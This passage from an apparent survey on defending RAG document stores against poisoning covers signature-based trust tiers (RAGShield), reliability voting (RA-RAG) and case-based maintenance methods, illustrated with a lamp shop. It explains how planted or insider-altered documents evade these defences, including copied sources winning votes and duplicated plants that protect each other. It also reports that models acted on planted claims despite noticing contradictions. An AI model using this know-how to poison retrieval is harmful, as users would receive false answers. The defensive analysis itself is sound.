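Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to false reports and recommend that a person check its findings. Cui and Liu exclude false reports from their study. Checking a log can catch a reporter who invents an answer, but not the competitor, who quotes a real one. To catch the competitor, someone has to compare the answer with a source outside the document store, such as the manager responsible for returns.

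The shop could suspend a flagged page until that check is complete. But if a single report is enough to suspend a page, an attacker can still make the current policy unavailable for a few days. It would be safer to keep an officially approved page in use unless staff confirm the error, and to suspend unapproved pages sooner. The shop could also look at a page's history before acting on a complaint. Case-based reasoning systems keep a similar record for each stored case, called a liability set, which lists the other cases it helps to misclassify.

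## RAGShield and RA-RAG: judging documents by their source

The lamp shop can specially protect its approved pages only if the system can recognise them. A page's text is poor evidence that the shop approved it, because an outsider can imitate the shop's tone and copy its address. RAGShield checks who signed a document and ranks it by a preset trust level. RA-RAG needs no signatures and estimates a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources.

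### Signatures and trust tiers

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposed signed documents for the assistants that US government agencies use to answer questions about taxes and benefits. In the first version, from April 2026, the publisher computes a hash of each document and signs it with a secret key. Before the document enters the store, the system recomputes the hash and checks the signature. If someone changed "30 days" to "7 days" after the document was signed, the hash no longer matches. An outsider can also sign a page, but not with a key the agency has approved.

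A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved this exact text, not that the text is true. The lamp shop's 2023 returns policy would still pass the check.

RAGShield places each document in one of five trust tiers and multiplies its similarity to the question by the trust value of its tier:

score(q, d) = sim(q, d) × trust(d)

Suppose a public page has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0.3, while an official page has a similarity of 0.60 and a trust value of 0.8. The public page scores 0.27 and the official page 0.48, so the official page ranks higher although it matches the question less closely.

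With these trust values, the page that an outsider planted in the lamp shop's store would fall from first place to fifth, out of the top three. The outdated 2023 policy would move up to first, just ahead of the current one, because both are official.

It can also rank a correct public page below a less useful official one. Suppose a customer asks whether a certain lamp flickers on a dimmer. A public forum post with a similarity of 0.90 correctly explains that it does, while an official page with a similarity of 0.60 gives only general advice about dimmers. The official page ranks higher, by the same 0.48 to 0.27. Even a perfect match on a public page can't score above 0.30, so every official page with a similarity above 0.375 outranks every public page. In the lamp shop's store, the page about furniture delivery times had a similarity of 0.47 to a question about returning lamps, which would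 be enough to outrank any public page.

### Does trust-weighted ranking remove planted documents?

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, separately tested the same formula on 120 health documents, ten of them planted. They set the trust values by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work to 0.30 for text written by AI. For each of ten questions, the system took the 15 most similar documents, multiplied the scores and kept the top five.

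The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%. The share of planted documents fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the ten questions. The drop is surprisingly small, since every planted document had a low trust value. The 15 candidates may have included too few trusted documents to fill the top five.

Ten questions are too few to establish the size of the effect, and the test relied on attackers labeling their documents honestly. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon acknowledge that an attacker who labels a false page as coming from a trusted source escapes the penalty entirely. Signatures are meant to prevent this, provided that the label depends on the key and not on the source stated in the document.

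### Labels that follow the least trusted source

When a text draws on several others, RAGShield gives it the lowest trust level among its sources. If an employee saves an answer based on the official returns policy and a forum post, the answer gets the forum post's lower level.

This rule addresses a danger from the Copilot demonstration, where text from a deleted false sales report could remain in a saved answer. A label would keep the saved copy at the report's trust level. But the label has to stay attached when people copy the text into an email or retype it, and an employee with a signing key could unknowingly raise the copy's trust level by signing it. The rule also lowers trust more often than necessary, since one forum post among ten official sources reduces the whole summary to the forum's level.

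These trust labels probably protect users better if software acts on them before the generator reads the documents, because it isn't safe to leave their use to the generator. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Cordon-MAS* that models can notice contradictions in the retrieved evidence and still act on the planted claims. They therefore restrict which information can reach the answer, and report that this cut attack success by 92.4% relative to an undefended system, across five datasets.

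### Zero successes, from a low starting point

The first test of RAGShield used 500 passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. With the full system in place, no attack that added new documents succeeded.

That result is weaker than it sounds because the attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time with no defence at all. If each rate covers all 200 questions, there were between 16 and 26 successful attacks to prevent. PoisonedRAG succeeded far more often in its own tests, so a defence that stops these weaker attacks may not stop the stronger ones. The store was also tiny, with one attack document for every eight genuine passages.

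RAGShield's design calls for Ed25519 signatures, which are made with a secret key and checked with a public one. The test simulated them with HMAC, which uses a single secret key for both, so anyone able to check a document could also forge one. This makes little difference in a laboratory test where nobody steals a key. But an agency with hundreds of publishers would have to issue keys, protect them and cancel those of people who leave, and the test provides no evidence about how well that would work.

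Insiders who replaced existing documents succeeded 17.5% of the time against the full RAGShield system, a higher rate than the other attackers achieved with no defence in place. An insider has a valid key, so the altered document carries a valid signature, and RAGShield checks the content only of documents that are new to the store.

For the same reason, those checks cannot find a false document that was in the store before the agency installed RAGShield. If the agency signed its whole archive on the first day, the planted pages would get valid signatures too. Someone has to review the old documents first, or the agency has to keep them in a low tier until they are reviewed.

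### A theorem about the unsigned share

The first version includes a theorem that the attack success rate cannot exceed the share of unsigned documents in the store. If 90% of the documents are signed, attacks should succeed at most 10% of the time.

PoisonedRAG is a counterexample to the theorem if the store accepts unsigned documents. Its main test on Natural Questions added 500 planted texts to 2,681,468 genuine ones. If all the genuine texts had been signed, only about 0.02% of the store would have been unsigned, yet the attack succeeded on 97% of the target questions. The theorem in effect assumes that each answer comes from a randomly chosen document, but an attacker writes planted texts to rank high for the target question.

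The bound would make sense if the attacker could only alter existing unsigned documents and each question depended on exactly one document. A store with 10% of its documents unsigned would then have roughly 10% of its answers exposed. The bound fails as soon as the attacker can add documents, because five additions can fill the prompt for a chosen question while barely changing the unsigned share.

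Ranking by trust helps, but it can't fix the proof. On a question that no signed document covers, like the one about the invented hot dog contest, no trusted page ranks above an unsigned one, so the unsigned page reaches the generator whatever its trust value. If the system instead refuses every unsigned document, outsiders can't plant anything, so the bound is correct but unnecessary.

The theorem also fails against insiders. In a store where every document is signed, the unsigned share is zero, yet an insider can sign a false page. A later version of the paper omits the theorem and proves that a defence that checks only signatures doesn't reduce the success of an insider with a valid key at all.

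### Contradictions and honest updates

To catch insiders, RAGShield compares a new document with the stored ones. In the first version, the contradiction check uses a similarity band of 0.55 to 0.92, presumably to find documents on the same subject that differ in content. Legitimate updates also fit that description. In the earlier CleanBase example, the lamp shop's 2023 and current policies had a similarity of 0.87, inside that band. The first version reports no test on legitimate updates, so it is unclear how many the check would stop.

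The check can also miss attacks that change a single number in a text. In the later version, Patil measured how much such changes affect the text's embedding. Changing a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000 left the two texts with a similarity of 0.9998, far above the band. The average across 174 such pairs was 0.9989, and large changes had no more effect than small ones, because an embedding mainly represents the topic. The first version's embedding-based detection missed 79 of 100 such attacks.

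The later version therefore extracts numbers. It records the subject, the group it applies to, the value and the unit from a statement such as "the standard deduction for single filers is $15,000". It then looks up the value other documents give for the same item. If three stored sources give $15,000 and a new one gives $15,500, the system blocks the new passage and supplies a trusted one that gives $15,000.

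On 2,742 passages from publications of the IRS, the US tax agency, this check caught all 430 attacks. But the test used only figures that appeared in at least two passages, as 86 of the 199 items did. For many of the others, probably nothing would have contradicted a changed figure. The software also missed amounts written in words, and in a separate test, attackers who knew how it worked got 43 of 139 altered figures past it.

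A genuine new figure would also disagree with all three old sources in that example. Patil adds a calendar of expected changes, such as tax amounts announced in October or November, and reports correct results in eight tests. The calendar flags changes outside the expected period, but a planted figure that arrives in November still passes. Operators also have to update the list of agreed figures when an agency publishes new ones, so a person still decides which change is genuine. A calendar would not help with the lamp shop's returns policy, which could change on any day.

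The reported false positive rate of zero is weak evidence about this problem, because Patil measured it on 100 general passages that contained no government figures for the system to check.

Agreement also becomes less useful if the older sources are already wrong. In a separate test with three correct sources per figure, the check found 83.3% of the altered figures, below the 99.5% minimum in one of the paper's theorems. With two of the three sources poisoned, it found 87.5%, but Patil notes that it may then flag the correct value instead of the false one. With all three poisoned, it found 45.8%.

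### RA-RAG: learning reliability from agreement

RAGShield's trust values come from people, who may be wrong about a source or know nothing about it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduced RA-RAG, which calculates a weight for each source before the system goes into use. A source might be a news site, a social media account or a politician.

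RA-RAG first collects questions about claims that the sources make. For each question, it retrieves documents from one source at a time and has the generator answer from that source alone. A second model checks whether each answer follows from the retrieved documents and replaces it with "I don't know" if it does not. RA-RAG then groups answers with the same meaning and repeats two steps:

1. Take a weighted vote on every question. All sources start with a weight of 1.
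2. Calculate each source's reliability w, the share of its answers that match the winning answers, leaving out "I don't know". Its new weight is v = N·w − 1, where N is the number of sources.

The process stops when the weights settle or after a fixed number of rounds. With N = 5, a source that matches 90% of the winning answers gets a weight of 3.5, and one that matches 40% gets a weight of 1. Two of the better sources would outvote three of the worse ones by 7 to 3. A source that matches 20%, the same rate as guessing at random among five answers, gets a weight of 0.

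To answer a customer's question, RA-RAG checks sources in order of reliability, starting with the most reliable. It skips those with nothing relevant and stops once it has answers from four sources, then chooses the final answer by weighted vote. With 1,000 sources, this took about nine model calls per question instead of 1,000, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

In the hardest test, Hwang and colleagues created nine artificial sources. The reliable ones were right 90% of the time and the unreliable ones 10%, and each source covered about 60% of the questions. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, which answers 25.3% of the questions correctly without documents.

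| Bad sources out of nine | 1 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 45.8% | 29.4% |
| RobustRAG | 67.6% | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Equal vote among sources | 74.0% | 63.4% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Weights from the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 69.9% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did nearly as well as a system that knew each source's true reliability, even when seven of the nine sources were bad. When only one source was bad, it had no advantage over an equal vote, which already worked.

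Majority opinion could identify the good sources in this test even though only two of the nine were good. The researchers generated each source independently, and every false answer was one of nine prepared for that question. Bad sources therefore usually contradicted one another, while the two good ones often agreed.

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. The estimates for two politicians were 17.5% and 53.9%, compared with 16.5% and 60.6% from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The estimate for an account that posts breaking news was 66.0%, compared with 73.8% from the researchers' own check. The politicians' statements were widely covered, and some of the retrieved articles may have repeated PolitiFact's verdicts, in which case the estimates were partly based on the ratings they were compared with.

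The formula is weak on subjects that only one source covers. If no other source answers a question, the lone source's answer wins the vote and counts as a match. A site full of invented events that nobody else reports could therefore earn a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that specialised topics are difficult because there are few references to compare. The lamp shop's returns period presents the same difficulty.

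### When sources copy one another

RA-RAG treats agreement between sources as evidence of truth, which is reasonable only if the sources reached their answers independently. Suppose five websites answer ten test questions. Two work independently and are right on all ten. The other three copy one another, so they give the same ten answers, but only six are right.

In the first vote, the three copies win the four disputed questions by 3 to 2. The copies match every winning answer, so their estimated reliability is 100%. The two accurate sites match six of ten, so theirs is 60%. The weights become 4 for each copy and 2 for each accurate site, and the copies win the next vote by 12 to 4. RA-RAG has reversed the true reliabilities, and repeating the steps does not change its estimates. The tests by Hwang and colleagues could not reveal this failure because none of their sources copied another.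 The Pravda network is a real example of this copying.

Database researchers had worked on this problem years before RAG. In *Data Fusion* (2015), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava look for copying in the errors that two sources share. Two careful sources will naturally agree on many true answers, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Let A₁ and A₂ be the accuracies of two sources, n the number of possible false answers and c the share of its entries that a copier takes from the other source. The probability that both give the same false answer is

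(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n if they are independent, and

c(1 − A₁) + (1 − c)(1 − A₁)(1 − A₂)/n if the second copies the first.

With two accuracies of 0.8, ten possible false answers and c = 0.8, the probability of a shared error is 0.4% without copying and about 16% with it. A shared error is therefore 40 times as likely under copying. A shared true answer is only 1.2 times as likely, so it gives almost no evidence of copying. The method then reduces a probable copier's vote by the fraction it probably copied.

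Dong and colleagues tested this on lists of book authors from 877 online bookstores and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Giving every store an equal vote produced the right list for 71% of the books. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, allowing for copying instead raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Copying did more damage in this collection than differences in accuracy. The ten stores that others copied most got only 58% right when they voted alone, so being copied was not a sign of quality.

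Finding shared errors is circular, because the system must first know which answers are false. If copied answers win the first vote, the system treats their shared errors as true. Dong and colleagues therefore account for copying from the first round. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the approach works poorly when sites copy from a good source, because they then share few errors. The approach can also misjudge chains of copies and groups of sites with a common origin.

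A deliberate attacker can leave even less to compare. The bookstore analysis examined pairs of stores that listed at least ten of the same books, but twenty new websites with one false page each would have no such history. An operator would therefore have to give new sources little weight until they build up a record. Attackers can build that record with honest pages or take over a source that already has one. Hwang and colleagues warn that a hacked account would keep its old weight until the next update.

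### Proof of origin and evidence of truth

In the later version of RAGShield, copies provide useful evidence of tampering. If four government publications repeat a tax figure and an insider changes it in one of them, comparing that one with the other three reveals the change. The comparison cannot reveal an error in the original decision, because all four would repeat it.

Genuine, careful sources also disagree. Li, Padman and Krishnan (2026), in *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer*, used handbooks from several institutions to answer real questions from transplant patients, and the answers depended on which handbook the system used. Even if every handbook carried a valid signature, a patient would still not know which advice to follow. A vote wouldn't necessarily settle the question either, because the institutions may treat different patients or follow different protocols.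 The system should probably name the institutions and show where they disagree.

A single trust value per source also doesn't account for the question being asked. A manufacturer's page is an excellent source for a lamp's wattage but a poor one for judging whether it is the best lamp to buy. *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore scores each pair of question and page, and keeps the source's interests separate from the factual support for its claim. A high score means someone should review the page sooner, not that the page is false.

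The lamp shop could use signatures to control who may change the returns policy, and a signed expiry date could have retired the 2023 version on time. RA-RAG would suit a system that compares many independent news sites. But both methods apply a source's reputation to all its documents, so a mistaken page from a good source keeps a high rank no matter how many wrong answers it causes.

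## Case-based reasoning: removing stored cases that cause errors

A system can also judge a stored item by the errors it causes, regardless of who supplied it. Researchers had methods for this by the early 1990s in case-based reasoning, where a system solves a new problem by looking up a similar old one. A case is a past problem with its solution, and the stored cases make up the case base. Schack (2023), in *Case-Base Maintenance Beyond Case Deletion*, compares the approach to a judge applying precedents, or a doctor who remembers an earlier patient with similar symptoms.

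In 1994 Aamodt and Plaza described case-based reasoning as a cycle of four steps:

1. Retrieve the stored case most similar to the new problem.
2. Reuse its solution, adapted to the differences between the two problems.
3. Revise the result if it turns out to be wrong when someone tries it.
4. Retain the new problem and its corrected solution as a new case.

Suppose an estate agent's system has to value a house of 120 square metres. It retrieves a similar house of 100 square metres that sold for $300,000 and scales the price up to $360,000. The new house then sells for $330,000, so the system corrects its estimate and stores the case with the true price.

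An ordinary RAG system performs only the first two steps. It gets no feedback on whether its answer was right, and it stores nothing afterwards. A case-based system stores a new case for each problem it solves, so its own mistakes can enter the case base. The revise step, however, provides evidence about which cases are wrong.

### Why growing case bases needed upkeep

Wilson and Leake (2001) report in *Maintaining Case-Based Reasoners* that case bases by then ranged from thousands to millions of cases. A larger case base takes longer to search, and at some point the extra search time outweighs the benefit of more cases. Cases from many sources may also contradict one another or contain errors. In their account, maintenance therefore includes deleting and correcting cases and changing the records of how often each case succeeded or failed.

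Schack notes that better indexes and faster computers have since solved much of the speed problem in all but the largest case bases. Speed is also a weak reason to delete documents from a RAG store, because modern retrievers can search millions of texts. But the early work on speed produced a safeguard that matters for any kind of deletion.

At the time, a common way to choose what to delete was to estimate how much time each stored item saved:

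utility = (how often the system uses it × average time saved) − time spent checking whether it applies

This rule works well for a program that can solve every problem from basic principles and uses its memory only to go faster. Smyth and Keane (1995) pointed out in *Remembering To Forget* that a pure case-based system has no such fallback. If it deletes the only case that applies to some kind of problem, it can no longer solve that kind of problem.

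### Keeping the only case that solves a problem

Smyth and Keane measure a case's contribution by two sets. Its coverage is the set of problems that it can help to solve. A problem's reachability set contains the cases that can solve it. Nobody can list every future problem, so they use the stored cases themselves as a sample:

Coverage(c) = { c′ in the case base : the system can adapt c to solve c′ }

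Reachable(c) = { c′ in the case base : the system can adapt c′ to solve c }

A case is pivotal if no other case can solve it. Suppose the lamp shop keeps a case base of repairs, and only one case covers the transformer of a rare 1960s ceiling lamp. Customers may ask about that lamp once in three years, but without this case the shop could not help them.

At the other extreme, an auxiliary case covers only some of the problems that another single case covers. Support cases come in groups with equal coverage, such as three records of the same loose bulb holder. The shop can delete any two of those records, but not all three. Spanning cases overlap with areas that other cases cover, and become necessary only if the shop deletes some of those other cases.

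Smyth and Keane's method, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then cases from the largest support group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only as a last resort. A second version uses the time-saving formula to choose between cases of equal importance.

They tested both versions on a small system for valuing homes. It started with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and could store up to 75. With either version of footprint deletion, the system could still solve every problem. With random deletion, the share fell to 86% by the end. With deletion by the time-saving formula, it fell to 80%, because the formula could not identify rarely used cases that the system could not replace.

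The 50 cases consisted of 20 pivotal cases, 5 auxiliary cases and 25 support cases in seven groups. In principle, the 20 pivotal cases and one support case from each group should be enough, for a total of 27. When the system had room for slightly more than 25 cases, footprint deletion preserved about 90% of its original ability, compared with about 60% for the other two methods.

This is strong evidence that the method works as designed in one small system, but the method relies on future problems resembling the stored ones. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) add that a compact case base with wide coverage doesn't always perform well, especially when some problems are much more common than others. If nine in ten customers ask about returns, a shop might gain more from a second good page on returns than from the transformer case.

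A more serious limitation is that the method measures how useful a case is without checking whether it is true. *Competence Driven Case-Base Mining* reports that Smyth and Keane's algorithm is sensitive to noisy cases, meaning cases with errors. A false case about a subject that no other case covers would count as pivotal, so the system would delete it last. Applied to a document store, the method would also have deleted the page about the invented hot dog contest last.

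### Finding the case that misleads others

Delany and Cunningham (2004), in *An Analysis of Case-Base Editing in a Spam Filtering System*, both protected useful cases and searched for harmful ones. Their case base holds emails labelled as spam or legitimate. The filter labels a new email by looking at its nearest neighbours, the stored emails most similar to it.

An older way to clean such a case base is to predict each stored email's label from the labels of its neighbours. If the prediction differs from the stored label, the email is presumably mislabelled, and the system deletes it. A variant repeats this process until every remaining label matches its prediction. Both versions delete the email whose label was predicted wrongly, although the neighbour that caused the wrong prediction may be the faulty one.

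Delany and Cunningham's method, blame-based noise reduction, looks for that neighbour. Each stored email c has two sets:

Coverage(c) = { t : c helps to classify t correctly }

Liability(c) = { t : c helps to classify t wrongly }

The reachability set of an email t contains the stored emails that help to classify t correctly. Liability applies to a stored email c when t is misclassified and c is one of t's nearest neighbours but has a different label. No email is used to classify itself.

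The system starts with the email that has the largest liability set. It temporarily removes this email and checks whether the remaining emails still correctly classify everything in the removed email's coverage set. If they do, the system deletes the email permanently. If they misclassify even one, it puts the email back. It then moves on to the next email, until only emails with empty liability sets remain to be checked.

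In this invented example, a customer of the lamp shop has received five emails. For simplicity, each email has a position on a line, similar emails lie close together, and the filter copies the label of the nearest email. The customer wanted the newsletter but accidentally marked it as spam.

| Email | Stored label | Position | Nearest email | Coverage | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: shop newsletter | Spam (a mistake) | 0 | 2 | none | 2 |
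| 2: order confirmation | Legitimate | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3: delivery notice | Legitimate | 2.5 | 2 | none | none |
| 4: lottery prize | Spam | 10 | 5 | 5 | none |
| 5: loan offer | Spam | 11 | 4 | 4 | none |

Emails 1 and 2 are each other's nearest neighbours and have different labels, so each is liable for the other's misclassification. The system removes email 1 first. Its coverage set is empty, so removing it causes no new errors and it stays out. Next, the system removes email 2 and checks email 3, the delivery notice, whose nearest neighbour is now the lottery email. The filter would classify email 3 as spam, so the system puts email 2 back. The filter now labels all four remaining emails correctly.

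The older method would first delete emails 1 and 2, because each has a different label from its nearest neighbour. Repeating the procedure would delete the delivery notice, because its nearest remaining neighbour is spam. Only the two spam emails would be left, so the filter would classify every email the customer receives as spam.

Delany and Cunningham's method removes harmful emails first and then redundant ones. They compared it with earlier editing methods on four sets of 1,000 emails, each half spam and half legitimate. They report that the second stage removes far fewer emails than the alternatives and leaves a filter that is significantly more accurate on new emails. Keeping more examples therefore helped in spam filtering, where both spam and legitimate mail vary widely.

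The method treats every stored label as true, even when it is wrong. In the example, it counts email 2, the order confirmation, as misclassifying the newsletter, although email 2 gave the right answer and the newsletter's stored label was wrong. The method keeps email 2 only because it covers the delivery notice.

The method fails if the mistake is duplicated. Suppose the customer marks two nearly identical newsletters as spam, at positions 0 and −0.2. The first newsletter still causes the filter to misclassify the order confirmation, but it now also helps the filter classify the second newsletter as spam, which counts as correct because it matches the customer's label. If the system removes the first newsletter, the second one's nearest neighbour becomes the order confirmation, which has a different label. The system counts this as a lost classification and puts the first newsletter back.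 An attacker who plants two matching items can therefore use the coverage check to protect them.

### Waiting before deleting

Now suppose that email 1 really is spam, the first example of a new kind that imitates messages from shops. The customer's label is correct this time, but every position and set in the table stays the same, so the system still deletes the email. It loses its only example of the new spam because that example contradicted older mail.

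A later variant of the method, designed for spam that changes over time, doesn't delete a contradictory email immediately, because later emails may show whether it was a mistake or the start of a change. If more of the new spam arrives, the examples support one another and the filter learns to recognise it. However, two planted items can support each other in the same way.

Wilson and Leake distinguish maintenance based on a single snapshot of the case base from maintenance that tracks how the case base and its use change over time. A snapshot is enough to find a contradiction, but the history may show which side is newer and whether it is gaining support.

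IB3, an algorithm that Aha, Kibler and Albert published in *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (1991), decides how long to wait by using statistics. It keeps a count of how often each stored example predicts the right label for new ones. With few predictions, the true accuracy could be much higher or lower than the observed share p, so IB3 calculates a range:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

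Here n is the number of predictions and z sets the desired confidence. IB3 calculates a similar range for the frequency of the example's label among all examples. If the example's accuracy is clearly higher than this frequency, IB3 uses it to classify new examples. If its accuracy is clearly lower, IB3 deletes it. Otherwise, IB3 keeps the example and continues to track its accuracy.

If 500 of 1,000 emails are spam, the range for the label "spam" is 47% to 53%. The table shows 90% ranges (z = 1.645) for four invented records of spam examples.

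| Correct predictions | Range for the true accuracy | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 13–56% | Wait |
| 12 of 40 | 20–43% | Delete |
| 9 of 10 | 65–98% | Use |
| 100 of 200 | 44–56% | Wait |

The first two examples both have an observed accuracy of 30%, but ten predictions are too few to rule out bad luck. An example's accuracy must be compared with its label's frequency because, if 90% of all emails were legitimate, an example labeled legitimate would be right about 90% of the time even if it were matched to emails at random.

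IB3 can test an example without relying on it. When a new email arrives, IB3 predicts its label from the nearest trusted example, but also updates the records of untrusted examples that are at least as close. Staff could test a new page in a document store similarly, by having the generator draft a second answer that uses the page and is hidden from the customer. They could then compare the two answers before putting the page into use. This would double the number of model calls for the questions in the test.

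A lifetime record is slow to reflect a change in the facts. If the lamp shop's 2023 returns policy had led to 100 correct answers before the rule changed, it could cause 100 wrong ones before its accuracy dropped to 50%, as in the last row. The current policy would start with no record. For facts that can change, a defender should count only recent results or reset the record whenever a new version appears.

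### When feedback comes late or never

All these methods assume that someone eventually supplies the right label. Leake and Whitehead (2007), in *Case Provenance*, question this assumption. They cite a help desk where, on average, fewer than 8% of users responded to requests for feedback. In product design, a fault may appear only after months or years, when designers have already reused the faulty case.

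Without feedback, a system can base new decisions on its own earlier guesses. In one of their examples, a system decides on loans of $20,000 by copying the decision for the applicant with the nearest income. It starts with two stored cases, a refusal at an income of $40,000 and an approval at $125,000. Three people then apply, with incomes of $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000. If they apply in that order, the system refuses the first because $60,000 is closer to $40,000 than to $125,000. It stores this refusal, uses it to refuse the second applicant, and then uses the second refusal to refuse the third.

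If the richest person applies first, the system approves both that person and the one with $80,000. The applicant with $60,000 is then equally close to a refusal and an approval. Changing the order of applications reverses at least two decisions, even though nobody has lied and the applicants' details are the same. A company that saves its assistant's answers as new documents could have the same problem, because early answers become sources for later ones.

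Leake and Whitehead propose recording each case's provenance, including the "parent" case from which the system derived it. If an expert later corrects the parent, the system can find and repair its "children", their children, and so on.

For example, the system valued the 120-square-metre house at $360,000 by adapting the price of a smaller house. Suppose it then used that estimate to value a 132-square-metre house at $396,000, adding 10% for the larger size. When the 120-square-metre house sells for $330,000, the system can add 10% to that price and correct the estimate for the larger house to $363,000.

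```
  House 1            House 2            House 3
  100 sq m    --->   120 sq m    --->   132 sq m
  $300,000           $360,000           $396,000    before the sale
  $300,000           $330,000           $363,000    after the correction
```

### How much passing on corrections helped

Leake and Whitehead tested this on two public data sets, one for predicting house prices in 506 areas around Boston and one for predicting the ages of 4,177 abalones (a kind of sea snail) from measurements such as length. Each system began with 100 cases with known answers and derived each new answer from the most similar stored case.

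They first varied the delay before the correct answer arrived, from one problem to 50. The average error in the case base rose until the first correction and then slowly fell. In another test, with no corrections, the error rose with the average number of adaptations between a stored answer and a known one. Mistakes accumulated as the system adapted answers it had already adapted.

In the main test, which was repeated 100 times, each system solved 200 problems. After each problem, a simulated expert corrected one randomly chosen case, and the system passed the correction to some of that case's relatives. Every method of passing on corrections did better than correcting only the chosen case. The best methods reduced the average error by 12% to 17%.

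Corrections passed to children and later descendants helped more than those passed back to parents. Leake and Whitehead's explanation is that a case can have many children but only one parent. Another possible reason is that passing a correction to a parent can make a correct case wrong. In the house example, scaling the second house's sale price back to 100 square metres would give the first house a price of $275,000, although it sold for $300,000. The procedure as they describe it makes no exception for a parent with a confirmed answer.

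The researchers also tried correcting similar cases instead of relatives. On the abalone data, this worked about as well as correcting children, but on the house prices it worked only about as well as correcting parents. It also took considerably longer, because the system had to search the whole case base for similar cases instead of following recorded links.

The largest effect came from using provenance differently, to choose which case the expert corrected. Correcting the case with the most adaptations between it and a known answer reduced the error by 75% on the abalone data and 82% on the house prices, compared with correcting a case chosen at random.

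Those figures probably overstate the value of counting adaptations. The first 100 cases already had correct answers, so a randomly chosen case often needed no correction. Choosing at random among only the cases that nobody has confirmed would also avoid this waste, but the test doesn't include that simpler rule, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from counting adaptations and how much from knowing which cases the system had derived.

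The results also depend on how much error each adaptation adds. Leake and Whitehead note that the gains would be smaller with an accurate adaptation method and larger with a poor one. Their method was deliberately simple, whereas a language model that copies a returns period into an FAQ will usually copy it correctly, so the gains may be smaller in that setting.

The rule that adapts the cases may also be at fault. Programs can learn such rules by comparing pairs of stored cases, and Jalali and Leake point out in *On Retention of Adaptation Rules* that each pair could produce a rule. A case base of 100 cases has 4,950 pairs, so there may be far more rules to check than cases. Leake and Dial (2008) extended the approach to rules in *Using Case Provenance to Propagate Feedback to Cases and Adaptations*. They use the record of how the system derived each case to pass feedback in both directions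 and to assess the rules involved. If many wrong estimates come from different houses but the same rule, the rule is the more likely cause.

A document store has similar processing steps. If a summarising program dropped conditions from several pages, staff should repair the program and run it again on the originals. Correcting only the pages that customers have complained about would leave the same fault in the others. Staff can find the common cause only if the store records which program and source documents were used to produce each page.

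### Coverage and liability for documents

A defender could build coverage and liability sets for documents from a list of test questions with approved answers. The system answers each question with all the retrieved documents, then again with each document left out in turn. The defender adds the question to a document's liability set if leaving that document out turns a wrong answer into a right one, and to its coverage set if leaving it out turns a right answer into a wrong one.

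With 200 questions and five retrieved documents per question, this takes 1,200 model calls (200 for the first answers and 1,000 for the repeats). RAGOrigin looks for the documents responsible for one reported answer. A liability set collects such evidence over many questions, so it could expose a page that causes a few errors on each of several subjects.

If removing the lamp shop's 2023 policy led to the right answer about returning a lamp, that question would be in the policy's liability set. But a customer who bought a lamp in 2024 might ask which rules applied then. The old policy may be the only page with the answer, so this second question would be in its coverage set. Deleting the policy would lose that answer, so the shop should keep the page and state clearly which purchases it applies to, perhaps in its title.

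Leake and Whitehead describe a similar problem with a house that sold at an unusually high price because the buyers wanted to live near their babysitter. The price is correct, but estimates based on it will often be too high. They suggest attaching guidance to the case, such as a warning that it tends to produce high estimates. Adding a note is also a useful alternative to deleting true documents that mislead a model because they concern another year or place.

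Leaving out one document at a time, as RAGCharacter's masking does, can miss planted pages that support the same wrong answer. It can also undervalue useful pages. If two pages both give the current returns period, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither appears to matter. Deleting both at once could then remove the correct answer from the store. The defender has to delete one page at a time and retest after each deletion, as Delany and Cunningham's method does.

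Protection for sole sources also needs a stricter condition than the one Smyth and Keane used. A page should count as irreplaceable only if someone has checked the answer it supports. Otherwise, a planted page about an invented event would receive the strongest protection in the store.

If the shop had recorded that its FAQ, a translated leaflet and 40 saved chatbot answers all came from the 2023 policy, software could have listed all 42 for review when the return period changed to 30 days. RAGShield uses similar provenance links to pass a low trust level on to derived texts, whereas case-based reasoning uses them to pass on the correction itself.

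Documents are harder to repair automatically than house prices, because a page often has several sources and a language model may have reworded them all. Scaling a price takes one multiplication, but replacing "60 days" in a translated leaflet may also require changes to an example or a date further down. Holding the derived pages for review is safer than letting software rewrite them. If staff first find the error in the FAQ, they should also check the policy the FAQ was based on, but not change the policy to match, since the FAQ's writer may have copied it incorrectly.

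Saved answers should be treated separately from the start. Leake and Whitehead mention HOMER, a help-desk project that separates cases recorded by operators from those verified by a case author. A company could likewise keep its chatbot's answers out of the document store until someone has approved them.

### Why documents are harder to judge than cases

In Delany and Cunningham's experiments, every email had a label, so the software could check thousands of predictions without human help. Documents in a RAG store have no such labels, so someone has to write the test questions, approve the answers and update them when the facts change. If the lamp shop forgets to update an approved answer from 60 days to 30, the test will mark a correct answer as wrong and flag the current policy for deletion.

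Cases were also small. An email had one label and a house had one price, while a returns policy may contain twenty rules. Its coverage and liability sets can both be large, so deleting it and keeping it unchanged are both poor solutions. Schack proposes deleting parts of cases instead of whole ones, though mainly to save space. RAGCharacter's search for the responsible sentence is closer to what a defender of a document store needs.

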